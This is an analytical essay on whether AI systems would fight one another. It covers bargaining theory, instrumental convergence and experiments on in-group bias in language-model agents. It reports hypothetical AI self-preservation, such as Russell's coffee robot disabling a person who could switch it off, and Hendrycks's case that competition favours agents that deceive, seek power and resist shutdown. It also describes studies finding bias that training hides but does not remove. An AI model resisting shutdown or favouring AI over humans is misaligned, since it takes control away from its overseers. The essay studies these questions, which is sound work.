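Human leaders can't let others inspect their minds to prove that they aren't bluffing, but AI systems might be able to do something close to that. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies Fearon's theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. Two such systems could exchange copies of themselves for inspection. To guarantee a treaty, they could jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry it out, which would solve the problem of one side later having reason to break its promise.

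Inspection might also reveal a weakness that the other side could exploit. Clifton suggests that each system's copies could examine the other and report back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. In the 1904 case, a Japanese copy could have let a Russian inspector confirm the army's strength without passing on the plan of attack. The two sides could then have agreed to divide the prize according to the true odds. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* models this mathematically, with an agent disclosing information on condition that the other commits itself to an agreement. If both sides can disclose and commit in this way, they always have an outcome available that wastes nothing on conflict. They would also have to be sure that the copies were genuine, since a rival that wanted to bluff would have reason to supply a fake.

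Clifton expects several obstacles to remain. Early AGIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design trustworthy successors or understand how other AGIs work. Even systems that could do these things might not if becoming more transparent took time and a rival could pull ahead meanwhile. Some very complex systems may also have no short description of how willing they are to fight, so a rival could find out only by running computationally intensive simulations of what they would do in many situations.

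Better commitments can also cause wars. Suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 0.65, and B, before learning of this, binds itself to concede no more than 0.6. Both demands are within the range of 0.5 to 0.7, but they are incompatible, and neither side can now back down. A person might lose their nerve, but a program that was good at keeping commitments would carry out its threat. Clifton suggests backup rules that would require two systems with incompatible demands to bargain again before fighting. Both sides would also need to have those rules in place.

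Partial progress may therefore not reduce conflict. If AI systems became slightly better at making believable threats, they might make more of them, and some would fail and have to be carried out. Whether this happens depends on which abilities arrive first and how widely they spread, but the possibility suggests that developers can't count on greater capability alone to end conflict between AI systems.

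### Why machines might want the same things

Fearon's theory assumes a dispute already exists, so it doesn't explain why two AI systems would want the same territory. Often they will want it because their owners do and have told them to get it. A more ambitious explanation is that nearly any goal gives a system reason to want resources and to stay in operation.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone deliberately counteracted these tendencies. His example is a robot that only wants to play chess. It will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more games. It will also try to get more computers and energy, because they would let it play more or better games, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting anyone in the process.

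Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this pattern *instrumental convergence*, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive", noting that people file tax returns every year to save themselves trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An AI system might likewise defend itself in many situations without a survival instinct, just because it would need to exist later to finish its work. This matters for the argument about ancestry because such a calculation could produce much of the same behaviour as an evolved motive. But the behaviour should stop once the calculation changes, whereas an evolved motive might persist.

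In a debate with LeCun and Zador quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Someone nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would disable that person first. However small the risk, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button. It needs "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the robot's reward depends only on coffee. If the reward also included a large enough penalty for harming a person, a small risk of being switched off would not justify pressing the button.

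Thorstad (2026) builds a broader objection on this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that to predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that AI systems will want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they will accept the complete disempowerment of humanity.

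Thorstad also notes, but leaves to others, the more basic problem that many of these arguments assume AI systems have definite goals and act to maximise them. A language model trained to imitate text and then to be helpful may not have such goals. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer trying to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours for the sake of research. It refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model, unlike Russell's coffee robot, understood the objection, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would act if nobody had put the moral question to it so plainly.

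Omohundro argues that systems should become more like maximisers. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time travelling in circles, and competitors can exploit such inconsistencies to take its money. A system that can modify itself should therefore want to remove them. But Bostrom points out that an agent that never meets such a competitor has little to lose from being inconsistent, and may save effort by staying that way. Tarsney is also sceptical of this argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

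A better reply, from Tarsney, is that developers will choose to build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful, even if intelligence doesn't bring goals with it. Language-model agents are an early example. If these agents save enough human labour, developers will have strong commercial reasons to make them pursue their objectives more persistently.

He only partly defends instrumental convergence itself. He proves that power is useful, in a precise sense, for most possible goals, but also that this often isn't enough to predict which option an agent will choose. A port might give an agent more power than a mine, or less, depending on what the agent wanted to do. The prediction that agents will seek power is more reliable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since that would let it achieve almost anything. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents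 with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve those desires and to prefer choices that leave less to chance. The second tendency might favour a settlement over war, since the outcome of a war is uncertain.

These results make the instrumental argument weakest when two systems are evenly matched. Neither has near-absolute power within reach, and Bostrom himself accepts that agents facing rivals of similar strength may not find it worthwhile to seize more. The objections weaken the bargaining argument much less, because it requires only two moderately goal-directed agents working for different governments that want the same strait. Neither agent has to seek power over humanity or maximise anything.

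### How much of human war comes from drives

If most human wars came from bluffing, mistrust and shifting power, AI systems in the same position would have most of the same wars. If most came from hatred and the pursuit of glory, systems without those motives should be much more peaceful than we are. The strength of the inference from ancestry therefore depends on what caused most human wars, and nobody has a good answer to that. Fearon accepts that irrational causes are important but says we can't tell how important until we know what rational leaders would have done.

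Some of Fearon's evidence points to these obstacles as causes of war. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If Taylor was right, fear of a rival's growing strength was a very common cause of war, but this is one historian's judgement about one period. Fearon says only that German fear of Russia's growth made leaders more willing to risk a war in 1914, not that it produced the war by itself.

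Fearon also gives evidence against a purely rational account. If leaders disagree about who would win because each has private information, they should become less confident when the other side refuses to back down, since its refusal suggests that it knows something they don't. Yet Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis, though leaders often revise their view of how willing the other side is to fight. He infers that errors of reasoning may explain many disagreements about military strength better than private information does. Such errors need not come from a drive either. A machine could make them too, because the outcome of a complicated war is hard to work out.

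Research on revenge gives more weight to motives. A 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, summarised by Macé and colleagues, found that people don't seem to think about deterrence when deciding how to take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that would not deter anyone. We would expect this if people want to hurt those who wronged them for its own sake. But these findings are about individuals, and a cabinet deciding on war has advisers, budgets and time to calm down. The findings may therefore apply more to feuds than to wars between states.

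The same decision can fit both explanations. In a memo, an official attributed most of the American escalation in Vietnam to the wish to avoid humiliation, which sounds like pride. Fearon notes that scholars sometimes explain the same war by a practical concern for reputation. A leader could feel both motives and be unable to tell them apart, and the documents would look much the same under either explanation.

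Drives and obstacles can also cause a war together, a problem that better documents wouldn't solve. In the example with costs of 0.1 each, suppose both sides are slightly too confident. A thinks its chance of winning is 0.65, while B thinks A's chance is 0.55. Without spite, A will accept anything above 0.55 and B will concede anything below 0.65, so they can still settle. With spite of 0.5 on both sides, A insists on at least 0.617 and B will concede no more than 0.583, so they fight. Either correcting their beliefs or removing their spite would have prevented this war, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it was due to each.

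Historians can't rerun a crisis with leaders who lack pride or a desire for revenge, and every human government on record has been made up of people with both. Researchers can come closer to that experiment with AI agents by giving them the same odds of winning and the same losses from fighting, while varying how much each values harm to the other. This would show how much hostility adds to conflict between those agents, but not how much hostility human leaders bring to a real dispute.

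## The case that models learn group hostility from human text

Fearon's obstacles to agreement could lead two machines to war even if each one's only goal were the disputed land. A language model may also have picked up some human habits of group hostility, because it learned from text by people who praise their own side, distrust strangers and hold grudges. If so, step 3 of the inference from ancestry, that AI systems lack human drives, would fail.

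### Why prediction teaches a model to take sides

Pretraining penalizes a model for each word it predicts. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so it is small when the model expected that word and large when it didn't. Suppose that in a collection of political posts, an insult follows the words "They are" 30% of the time. For predicting whether an insult comes next, a model that puts the chance at 10% gets an average penalty of about 0.76, while one that puts it at 30% gets about 0.61. Training therefore pushes the model to expect insults as often as people write them, even if its developers don't want it to.

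The model can do better still by working out who is writing. Suppose half the posts come from partisans, who follow "They are" with an insult 60% of the time, and half come from people who never do. A model that can use the preceding text to distinguish the two groups lowers its average penalty to about 0.34. Training on prediction therefore rewards a model for representing the writer as a member of a group, with that group's friends and enemies. Real training text has far more kinds of writer, but the incentive is the same.

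A prompt can then make the model write like one kind of person, usually by giving it a *persona*, a short description of a character to play. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT an individualistic persona in English, German and French. Its responses rejected collectivist values more strongly than they supported individualist ones. A collectivist persona in Chinese, Japanese and Korean had a similar effect.

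All this explains how a model can write like a partisan. For AI agents to be hostile to other groups, the tendency must also persist through post-training, affect their decisions as well as their text, and include harming outsiders as well as favouring insiders. The evidence is weaker for each successive condition.

### "We are" and "They are"

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 56 models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2, for favouritism towards "us" and hostility towards "them". Each model wrote 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and a separate program classified each one as positive, neutral or negative. The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are" than after "We are". All but four models favoured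 "we", and all but six were harsher about "they".

Human writing shows the same pattern. In sentences from four web collections that developers commonly use for pretraining, the corresponding figures were 68% and 69%. Most of the models did not differ significantly from the human average.

To check whether training text causes the bias, Hu and colleagues trained some of the smaller models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, "we" sentences were 86% more likely than "they" sentences to be positive, and "they" sentences were 82% more likely than "we" sentences to be negative. Afterward, the figures were 361% and 550%. The researchers then filtered the tweets before training a small version of GPT-2. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences, the negative "they" sentences or both made little difference. Removing all of both kinds left the biases about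 as low as before the extra training, or lower, with almost no preference for "we".

This is good evidence that a model can learn group bias from text and that leaving out the right sentences can prevent it. But the filtering applied only to a small amount of extra training. The study did not include a model trained from scratch on text without group loyalty, which would have been far too expensive. Such loyalty also appears in much more text than sentences that begin with two particular words.

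The measure is also crude. One of the "We are" sentences that counted as negative was an apology to a customer, and "they" can refer to a pair of shoes. The gap in tone is so consistent across so many models that it probably reflects something about groups, but it doesn't show that any model wants to harm anyone.

Later training can reduce these biases. Hu and colleagues compared some related models with and without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The tuned models were less hostile to "they" but just as partial to "we". The published version of the study (2024), which covers 77 models, finds both biases in nearly all base models but only in some of those with further training. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) similarly reports that, in Chinese, instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in sentiment between the two groups,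 while a gap in toxic language was more persistent.

### From sentences to decisions

A model that writes like a partisan might still treat everyone alike when distributing benefits. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, tested this with six fairly small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each simulation split 20 agents evenly between two groups, Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and could compliment it, cooperate with it, offer an alliance, stay neutral, criticise it or gossip about a third agent. Friendly acts raised the trust between the two, measured from 0 to 1, and unfriendly acts lowered it.

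Agents trusted insiders and outsiders equally when the prompts didn't show the partner's group. When the prompts included it, all six models came to trust insiders more, by 0.014 to 0.100 at the end of the run. Two consecutive turns by one Qwen3 agent show how. The agent, a Kappa whose prompt described it as "diplomatic and fair", trusted both of its partners equally, at 0.50, but it gave the Tilon a neutral greeting and its fellow Kappa a compliment.

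When the labels were shown, the agents directed their friendliness towards insiders. Lee's rules then magnified the difference, because a compliment raised trust on both sides and every agent could see its own trust scores. No model criticised or gossiped more when the labels were shown, and Lee warns that an auditor who counted only hostile acts would find nothing wrong.

Lee also tested scarcity by limiting each agent to two offers of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its turns. The gap between groups didn't grow in any model, and in Qwen3 it shrank from 0.100 to 0.062. This is weak evidence about a fight over scarce land, because the quota limited each agent's generosity without making the two groups compete for anything. The quota also turned some friendly acts into neutral ones, which left fewer acts in which favouritism could appear.

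*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a design closer to Tajfel's original experiment. The researchers put 64 agents in two arbitrary groups and had each choose among 13 ways of dividing points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Giving one recipient more always meant giving the other less, at a rate that varied across three versions of the task. Agents favoured their own group in all three. When the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, this bias disappeared, but it returned when agents had reason to doubt that the humans were real.

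Like many of the games with human players, this design can't distinguish favouritism from malice, but its results suggest that the agents weren't very sensitive to how their favouritism affected outsiders when those outsiders were other AI agents.

### When giving costs something

In most such experiments, the agent hands out points it cannot keep. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) classifies another 2026 paper by Lee, *Toward a Social Psychology of AI*, as this type. Lee's paper sorts agents into arbitrary groups for a single division of points. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models on the task, both with points the agent could keep and with points it could not, and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

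Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to an insider minus the points it gave to an outsider, out of ten. Among the 12 models that showed a sizeable effect, median favouritism from the group label alone was about 6 points when the agent could keep nothing, and about 2 when it could keep points for itself. For example, an agent might keep four points, give four to the insider and give two to the outsider. With one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, deleting the statement that the agent would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from over half to a quarter. Models seem prone to act out their group membership when they choose between two labelled strangers and have nothing to gain or lose themselves.

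Experience had a much larger effect than the label when giving required a sacrifice. Chen let societies of eight agents play ten rounds and recorded every allocation in a log that the agents could see. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, this history increased favouritism by 3.5 to 8 points. The effect extended to strangers who had a familiar label but had never appeared in the games.

Chen then replaced the real logs with scripted ones. When the script showed everyone dividing points equally, favouritism fell to between 0 and 1.6. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, agents on all 15 models did too. The table shows favouritism in points for six models; negative numbers mean the outsider got more. Agents could keep points in every column but the first.

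| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving is costly | Script: each group favours itself | Script: own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

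By default, GPT-6 Astra split points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so it looked unbiased. After reading a log in which each group favoured itself, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. This favouritism was 0.2 points when the log showed only Astra's own past allocations, and 5.0 when it showed only other agents' allocations. Astra had been fair by default because it started with even splits and then saw the agents around it do the same.

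In another script, the insider had been stingy to the agent and the outsider generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models rewarded the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do, use group labels to extend that behaviour to strangers, and make exceptions for individuals whose past behaviour they can track. On this account, the agents have no fixed attachment to their group.

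I would be odd, though, if conformity were the whole explanation, because somebody has to start.

The agents in the live games followed a history that they had produced themselves. In 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, the label alone produced between 1.3 and 4.4 points of favouritism, even when giving was costly. A small initial bias like this could set a norm, which conformity would then strengthen. Astra, which had no such bias, never developed the norm.

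The size of these effects also depends on the prompt's wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to roughly zero. On the nine stronger models, the effect persisted under every wording.

### Whom models believe

Group labels also affect which claims a model accepts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, then showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. With no group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. When the groups were meaningless ones called Blue and Green, the rate for peers from the other group was 4.2%.

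The effect on trust in insiders is much smaller in models than in people. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues use for comparison, people's conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority came from their own group and fell to 8% when it came from another group.

Distrusting outsiders happened to make the models more accurate here, because the outsiders were always wrong. The same distrust hurt them in a variant where one outsider gave the correct answer against a wrong majority of insiders. Models then followed the majority 21.4% of the time, as if the outsider's support counted against the right answer. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the group effects, which suggests that these effects come partly from the models taking a shortcut.

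*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used detailed personas instead of arbitrary labels. After answering a question correctly, an agent was shown answers from two peers, one with a persona like its own and one with a very different one. When both peers were wrong, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B all adopted the similar peer's mistake more often than the dissimilar peer's. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also largely ignored correct answers from the dissimilar peer. Hiding the personas nearly eliminated the bias, so the content of the answers can't explain it. But people with similar backgrounds may share relevant knowledge, so some of this trust could be a reasonable guess about who is reliable.

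Models might also take sides with other models. *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito et al., 2025) reports that language models favour text written by language models over text written by people. Loyalty could explain this, but so could a preference for a familiar style. To distinguish the two, researchers have to change the label while keeping the text or agent the same. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this for cooperation between agents built on different model families. Naming the families in the prompt made cooperation worse, and tests with false names showed that the label was responsible, regardless of the actual model.

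### A drive, conformity or a famous experiment

These results could come from a learned drive to favour one's own group, conformity to whatever norm appears in the context, or recall of a famous experiment described in the models' training data.

Models may well be recalling Tajfel's study, because many textbooks describe it and its results. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for recall by running classic psychology experiments in several versions. The prompts varied in whether they named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and in whether they used the textbook materials or invented ones.

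Recall, or something like it, clearly explains some results. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never did so when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but when the prompt named it, the model went along 83% of the time with the textbook lines and 39% of the time with invented symbols. In some replies it stated the correct answer but then gave the group's.

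Bose ran the minimal-group test only on gpt-oss-120B. In prompts that named the study, the model gave insiders an advantage of 22% to 25% of the points when the groups were fans of Klee and Kandinsky, as in the original. With nonsense names and an explicit coin toss, the advantage was 13% to 15%. (These figures exclude a disagreeable persona, which reduced favouritism to about 8% in both versions.) The human figure is about 35%. Familiar material therefore seems to account for only part of the model's favouritism. The rest could also involve recall, since a model that has learned how such experiments usually turn out could apply the pattern to new names.

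Refusals make the comparison less reliable, because each version lost a different share of its answers and nobody knows how the model would have divided the points in those trials. Without a persona, the model refused to divide the points between the textbook groups in 14% of trials when the prompt didn't name the study, and in 24% when it did. With the invented groups, refusals fell from 19% to 10% when the prompt named the study.

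Chen's reversed scripts are stronger evidence against recall. A model reciting Tajfel's result would favour its own group, but the agents favoured outsiders after seeing their own group do so. This argument applies to the effect of history, but not to the large effect of the bare label when the agents lose nothing by giving, which looks much more like a performance.

Conformity explains the reversals, and it fits how these models learn. Pretraining taught them to continue patterns in text, and a log in which Blue agents keep giving to Blue agents is text with a pattern. On this reading, models have learned from human text to go along with a group, whatever the group does. This is less alarming than a drive toward group hostility if the surrounding agents are fair, but it could be just as dangerous if they aren't, because a few hostile agents might set an example for the rest.

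The reversals are some evidence against the agents having a drive to favour their own side, since someone strongly attached to a group would presumably hesitate to copy its generosity to rivals. But Chen ran no human participants, so it is unclear how much more readily these agents switch than people would. The disappearance of the label effect when nobody can see the labels isn't evidence against a drive, because people can't favour their own side either without knowing who is on it.

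A drive should also make an agent give something up, and the label results are weaker evidence of this than they seem. An agent that gives away six points loses the same amount whether it splits them four and two or three and three, so it can favour the insider without giving up anything extra. Agents did give away more after ten rounds together, keeping at most 2.8 of their ten points on all but two of the OpenAI models, but by then they had a log of generous giving to copy. The best candidate for a learned disposition is the weak lean towards insiders, about 2 points in 10, that remains when giving more means keeping less.

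Such a bias could also arise without human text. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that learned from images and reward alone. They developed colour biases because they had become familiar with agents of one colour and associated them with reward. Enough good experiences with the other colour could undo the bias, though this took longer than acquiring it. Familiarity can't explain why a language model favours a Kappa over a Tilon on first meeting, so human text remains the more likely source of that effect.

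### Which human mechanisms have turned up

These agents show some of the coalitional psychology that evolutionary theorists ascribe to people, mostly the parts that concern loyalty. Most clearly, they remember who belongs to which group. Chen's agents kept favouring members of their group after the labels disappeared, because they recognised those members by name. On nearly every model, the favouritism stopped when the same members appeared under new names. On 14 of 15 models, an agent that had moved to a new group also favoured strangers from that group over strangers from its old one.

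The evidence that models treat a group as a single agent is mixed. Chen had two members of an agent's own group persecute it for five rounds while the others went along. In 12 of 15 models, the victim then gave much less to the members who had only gone along. But when one member cheated in a tournament, agents treated the rest of the group almost exactly as before. Persecution by the other group made some models favour their own group more and others less.

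With 14 of 15 models, nearly all agents spent a point to publicly disavow a member of their own group who had cheated. This only partly matches punishing free riders, because disavowal took nothing from the cheat. No agents punished deserters. When the rest of the group excused the cheat, agents built on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3 became much less willing to spend the point, which again looks like conformity.

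Victims running on the stronger models also showed something like a grudge. Fifteen rounds after the persecution ended, they still gave their persecutors almost nothing, even if the persecutors had apologised or returned the points. This isn't enough to count as hate in Tooby and Cosmides's sense, because an agent that withholds points doesn't give up anything to hurt its enemy.

The experiments here have so far shown only half of parochial altruism. Agents gave insiders points they could have kept, but no experiment showed them giving something up to harm outsiders. Soffer and colleagues mention a more dramatic incident outside the laboratory, at the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents called themselves "the swarm" and pressed one another to conform, even to the point of "bravely dying for the collective". Human fiction is full of such language, but without a controlled comparison,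 it is hard to say whether the agents would have said the same under a different prompt.

These experiments didn't test the mechanisms closest to fighting. They don't show whether agents attack more readily when they outnumber an opponent, withdraw when they bear most of the danger, refuse to join a raid if one member will keep the spoils, or fight harder when their own side is watching. They also don't show whether agents would unite over a shared injury, use anger to bargain, expel members with few allies, or attack isolated outsiders. Simulated wars, which do let agents attack, are separate evidence.

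The experiments on models' decisions have found in-group favouritism and very little aggression. Balliet and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, whose bias came from extra generosity to insiders. Withholding help can still harm outsiders, for instance if a network of agents stops sharing warnings with them, but it does not threaten them with organised attack.

### What else the text teaches

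Human writing also includes peace treaties, memoirs by disillusioned soldiers and much moral condemnation of war, and training penalizes bad predictions of these texts too. If people usually respond to news of a massacre with horror, a model that gives horrified responses a higher probability than approving ones will predict their words better. In Hu and colleagues' study, one base model completed "They are" with a sentence that ended "the true friends of all people".

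The agents' behaviour reflects this side of the record too. In Lee's simulations, most models chose compliments or cooperation far more often than unfriendly actions, and the Llama agents gave compliments on about 85% of their turns. Before they had any shared history, agents running on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models Chen tested gave somewhat more to the poorer of two strangers. As accounts of human quarrels might lead one to expect, agents persecuted by members of their own group regained the most attachment to it when the other members publicly reprimanded the culprits, and less after an apology or repayment.

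Pretraining on human text therefore gives a model examples of both war and reconciliation, and something else, perhaps post-training, has to determine which it imitates. If Marks and colleagues are right that post-training mostly selects one helpful character from the many a base model can portray, then that character need not be hostile even if the base model can represent hostility.

This may explain why the agents in Wang, Gu and colleagues' experiment stopped favouring their own group when they thought the outsiders were human. Similarly, the models Soffer and colleagues tested discounted a majority from another model family or an arbitrary group, but did not clearly discount a majority of humans. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded deference to people. If so, a habit of treating humans well might do nothing to restrain two AI systems in conflict, because they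 would be dealing mainly with each other. Post-training could also make a model more hostile, for instance if human raters reward spite.

### Whether post-training removes the bias or hides it

A model that behaves fairly under ordinary prompts may have lost its group bias, or it may still have a bias that other prompts could bring out. The difference matters because an agent in a real dispute will meet prompts, histories and rivals that its developers didn't anticipate.

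Some evidence suggests that training hides group bias without removing it. The model Bose tested refused to divide points by group in 10% to 24% of trials when it had no persona, but in less than 5% when a single sentence told it that it was agreeable or disagreeable. When it did divide the points, it usually favoured its own group. Bose also cites the Silenced Bias Benchmark, in which researchers disabled the internal signal that leads a model to refuse and found group preferences that the refusals had concealed. Bias against humans also returned when their identity was in doubt, which is another sign that training had left the bias in place and added a rule about when to apply it.

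GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are harder to classify. Neither showed much bias when given only a group label, whether or not giving was costly, so their default fairness was real and not a refusal to answer. But both strongly favoured their own group after reading about a society whose members did the same.

Claude Opus 5.5 comes closest to having lost the bias. When its group favoured outsiders, it did too, by 3.2 points, but when its group favoured its own members, it followed by only 0.8 points. Simple conformity would have led it to copy both. Its training seems to have made it reluctant to favour its own group, even when everyone around it did. However, Chen tested it with only eight societies per condition, and without an earlier version of the model to compare, the result can't show which stage of training was responsible.

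The most direct test would give one model, before and after post-training, the same choices that require a sacrifice, with the same personas and scripted histories. But Lee left base models out because they can't reliably produce answers in the required format. The coin-flip test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed no such format. A similar test could give both versions a message that ends just before revealing which of two groups would receive a benefit or suffer a loss. If post-training had removed the bias, the post-trained version should show no preference between the groups, even when the preceding text came from a society at war.

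## The case that competition would select for aggression

Suppose one developer trained all group bias out of its models. Its rivals might not, and if their more aggressive systems won more customers or more battles, people would go on copying those systems. This is the objection to step 2 of the inference from ancestry, the claim that AI systems did not evolve as humans did. If the objection is right, AI systems could end up with some of our worst traits without learning them from us.

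### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, begins with the conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated. None of them mentions genes:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Web browsers meet all three conditions. Internet Explorer lost its users as it became slow and incompatible with newer websites, and Microsoft then based its next browser on the technology behind Google's Chrome. AI systems also meet the conditions, because developers adapt models to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and drop those that nobody uses. Even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors if its developers reuse earlier designs and data.

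It is hard to dispute that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection, but bread recipes meet them too, so this alone doesn't show that AI systems will become ruthless. That depends on which traits help a system spread. Hendrycks expects people to have less and less say over those traits, because competition will push them to hand decisions to AI systems. A company might have an AI system write advertisements from detailed instructions. After a year without mistakes, its managers stop checking the work. Later they just ask for a successful campaign, and eventually they give the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Each step saves money, so companies that refuse fall behind. Governments face the same pressure from rival governments.

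Competition should cause selfish traits to spread. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable illegal things. Unless the fines outweigh the profits, it will earn more and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects competition to also favor agents that deceive people, gather power or make themselves hard to switch off. Once AI systems design their own successors, people would lose their influence over the next generation, and a generation might last only minutes.

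Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. The lion doesn't need to understand this for the habit to spread.

His main evidence that competition already erodes safety is the history of AI design. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that teach themselves and that nobody fully understands, because these perform better. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they will accept aggression, which customers are much more likely to notice and dislike.

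### Whom AI systems would cooperate with

Natural selection has also produced a great deal of cooperation. Hendrycks reviews the ways it can do this and argues that most of them would lead AI systems to cooperate with each other and not with humans.

Reciprocity depends on each side having something to offer. People seldom cooperate with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks that far more capable AI systems would have as little reason to cooperate with people. A good reputation is likewise useful only among those whose help one needs.

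*Kin selection* favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. By the standard rule, a gene for helping spreads when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds what the helper gives up. Hendrycks points out that we are more closely related to cows than to any AI system, and that this kinship has not protected cows from us. He expects kin selection to make AI systems favour one another. *Group selection*, in which cooperative groups outcompete others, could be worse. Groups made up only of AI systems might outcompete groups that include humans, and competition between groups favours hostility to outsiders as well as kindness to insiders, for which Hendrycks gives the example of chimpanzees.

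But AI systems probably would not form one family. Two models from rival companies may have similar designs, but neither spreads when the other does. If they compete for the same customers and chips, selection should favor conflict between them before it favors an alliance against humans. The Ngogo chimpanzees killed members of their own species. Hendrycks himself warns that evolution could leave AI systems in perpetual conflict, though he says so mainly to persuade people who would welcome AI as humanity's successor.

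He also considers whether more intelligent systems would be more moral. Greater intelligence would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths favour human beings, and the systems act on them. He prefers to rely on better incentives in training, something like a conscience inside the model, and institutions such as an alliance of cooperative AI systems that restrains any system trying to exploit the others. Such an alliance would itself be a coalition and would need many of the abilities that make joint attack possible.

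### Dogs and other domesticated animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of *Darwinian spaces*, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithfully traits pass from parent to offspring, whether small changes produce small differences in success, and how much success depends on an individual's own traits. In the clearest cases, many slightly different individuals inherit their traits from a few parents, and no one directs the process.

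AI development differs from blind selection. Companies borrow ideas from each other, so a system can inherit features from many lineages, and engineers often make large changes in a single step. Most importantly, people direct the process. They have some idea of what a change will do before they try it, and they decide which versions to keep. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more people direct the process, the less reason there is to expect the traits that blind selection tends to produce.

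Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders of many kinds of dog killed animals that attacked people, or stopped them from breeding, so meekness spread. This was natural selection by Lewontin's definition, yet it produced the opposite of selfishness. In an appendix, Hendrycks says the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection takes place in both cases, but think the distinction is crucial to what it produces.

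Competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators and courts punish failures. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed poor security at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its inner workings are hard to understand. However, early breeders knew nothing about genes and still produced tame animals, though their methods sometimes went wrong, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous.

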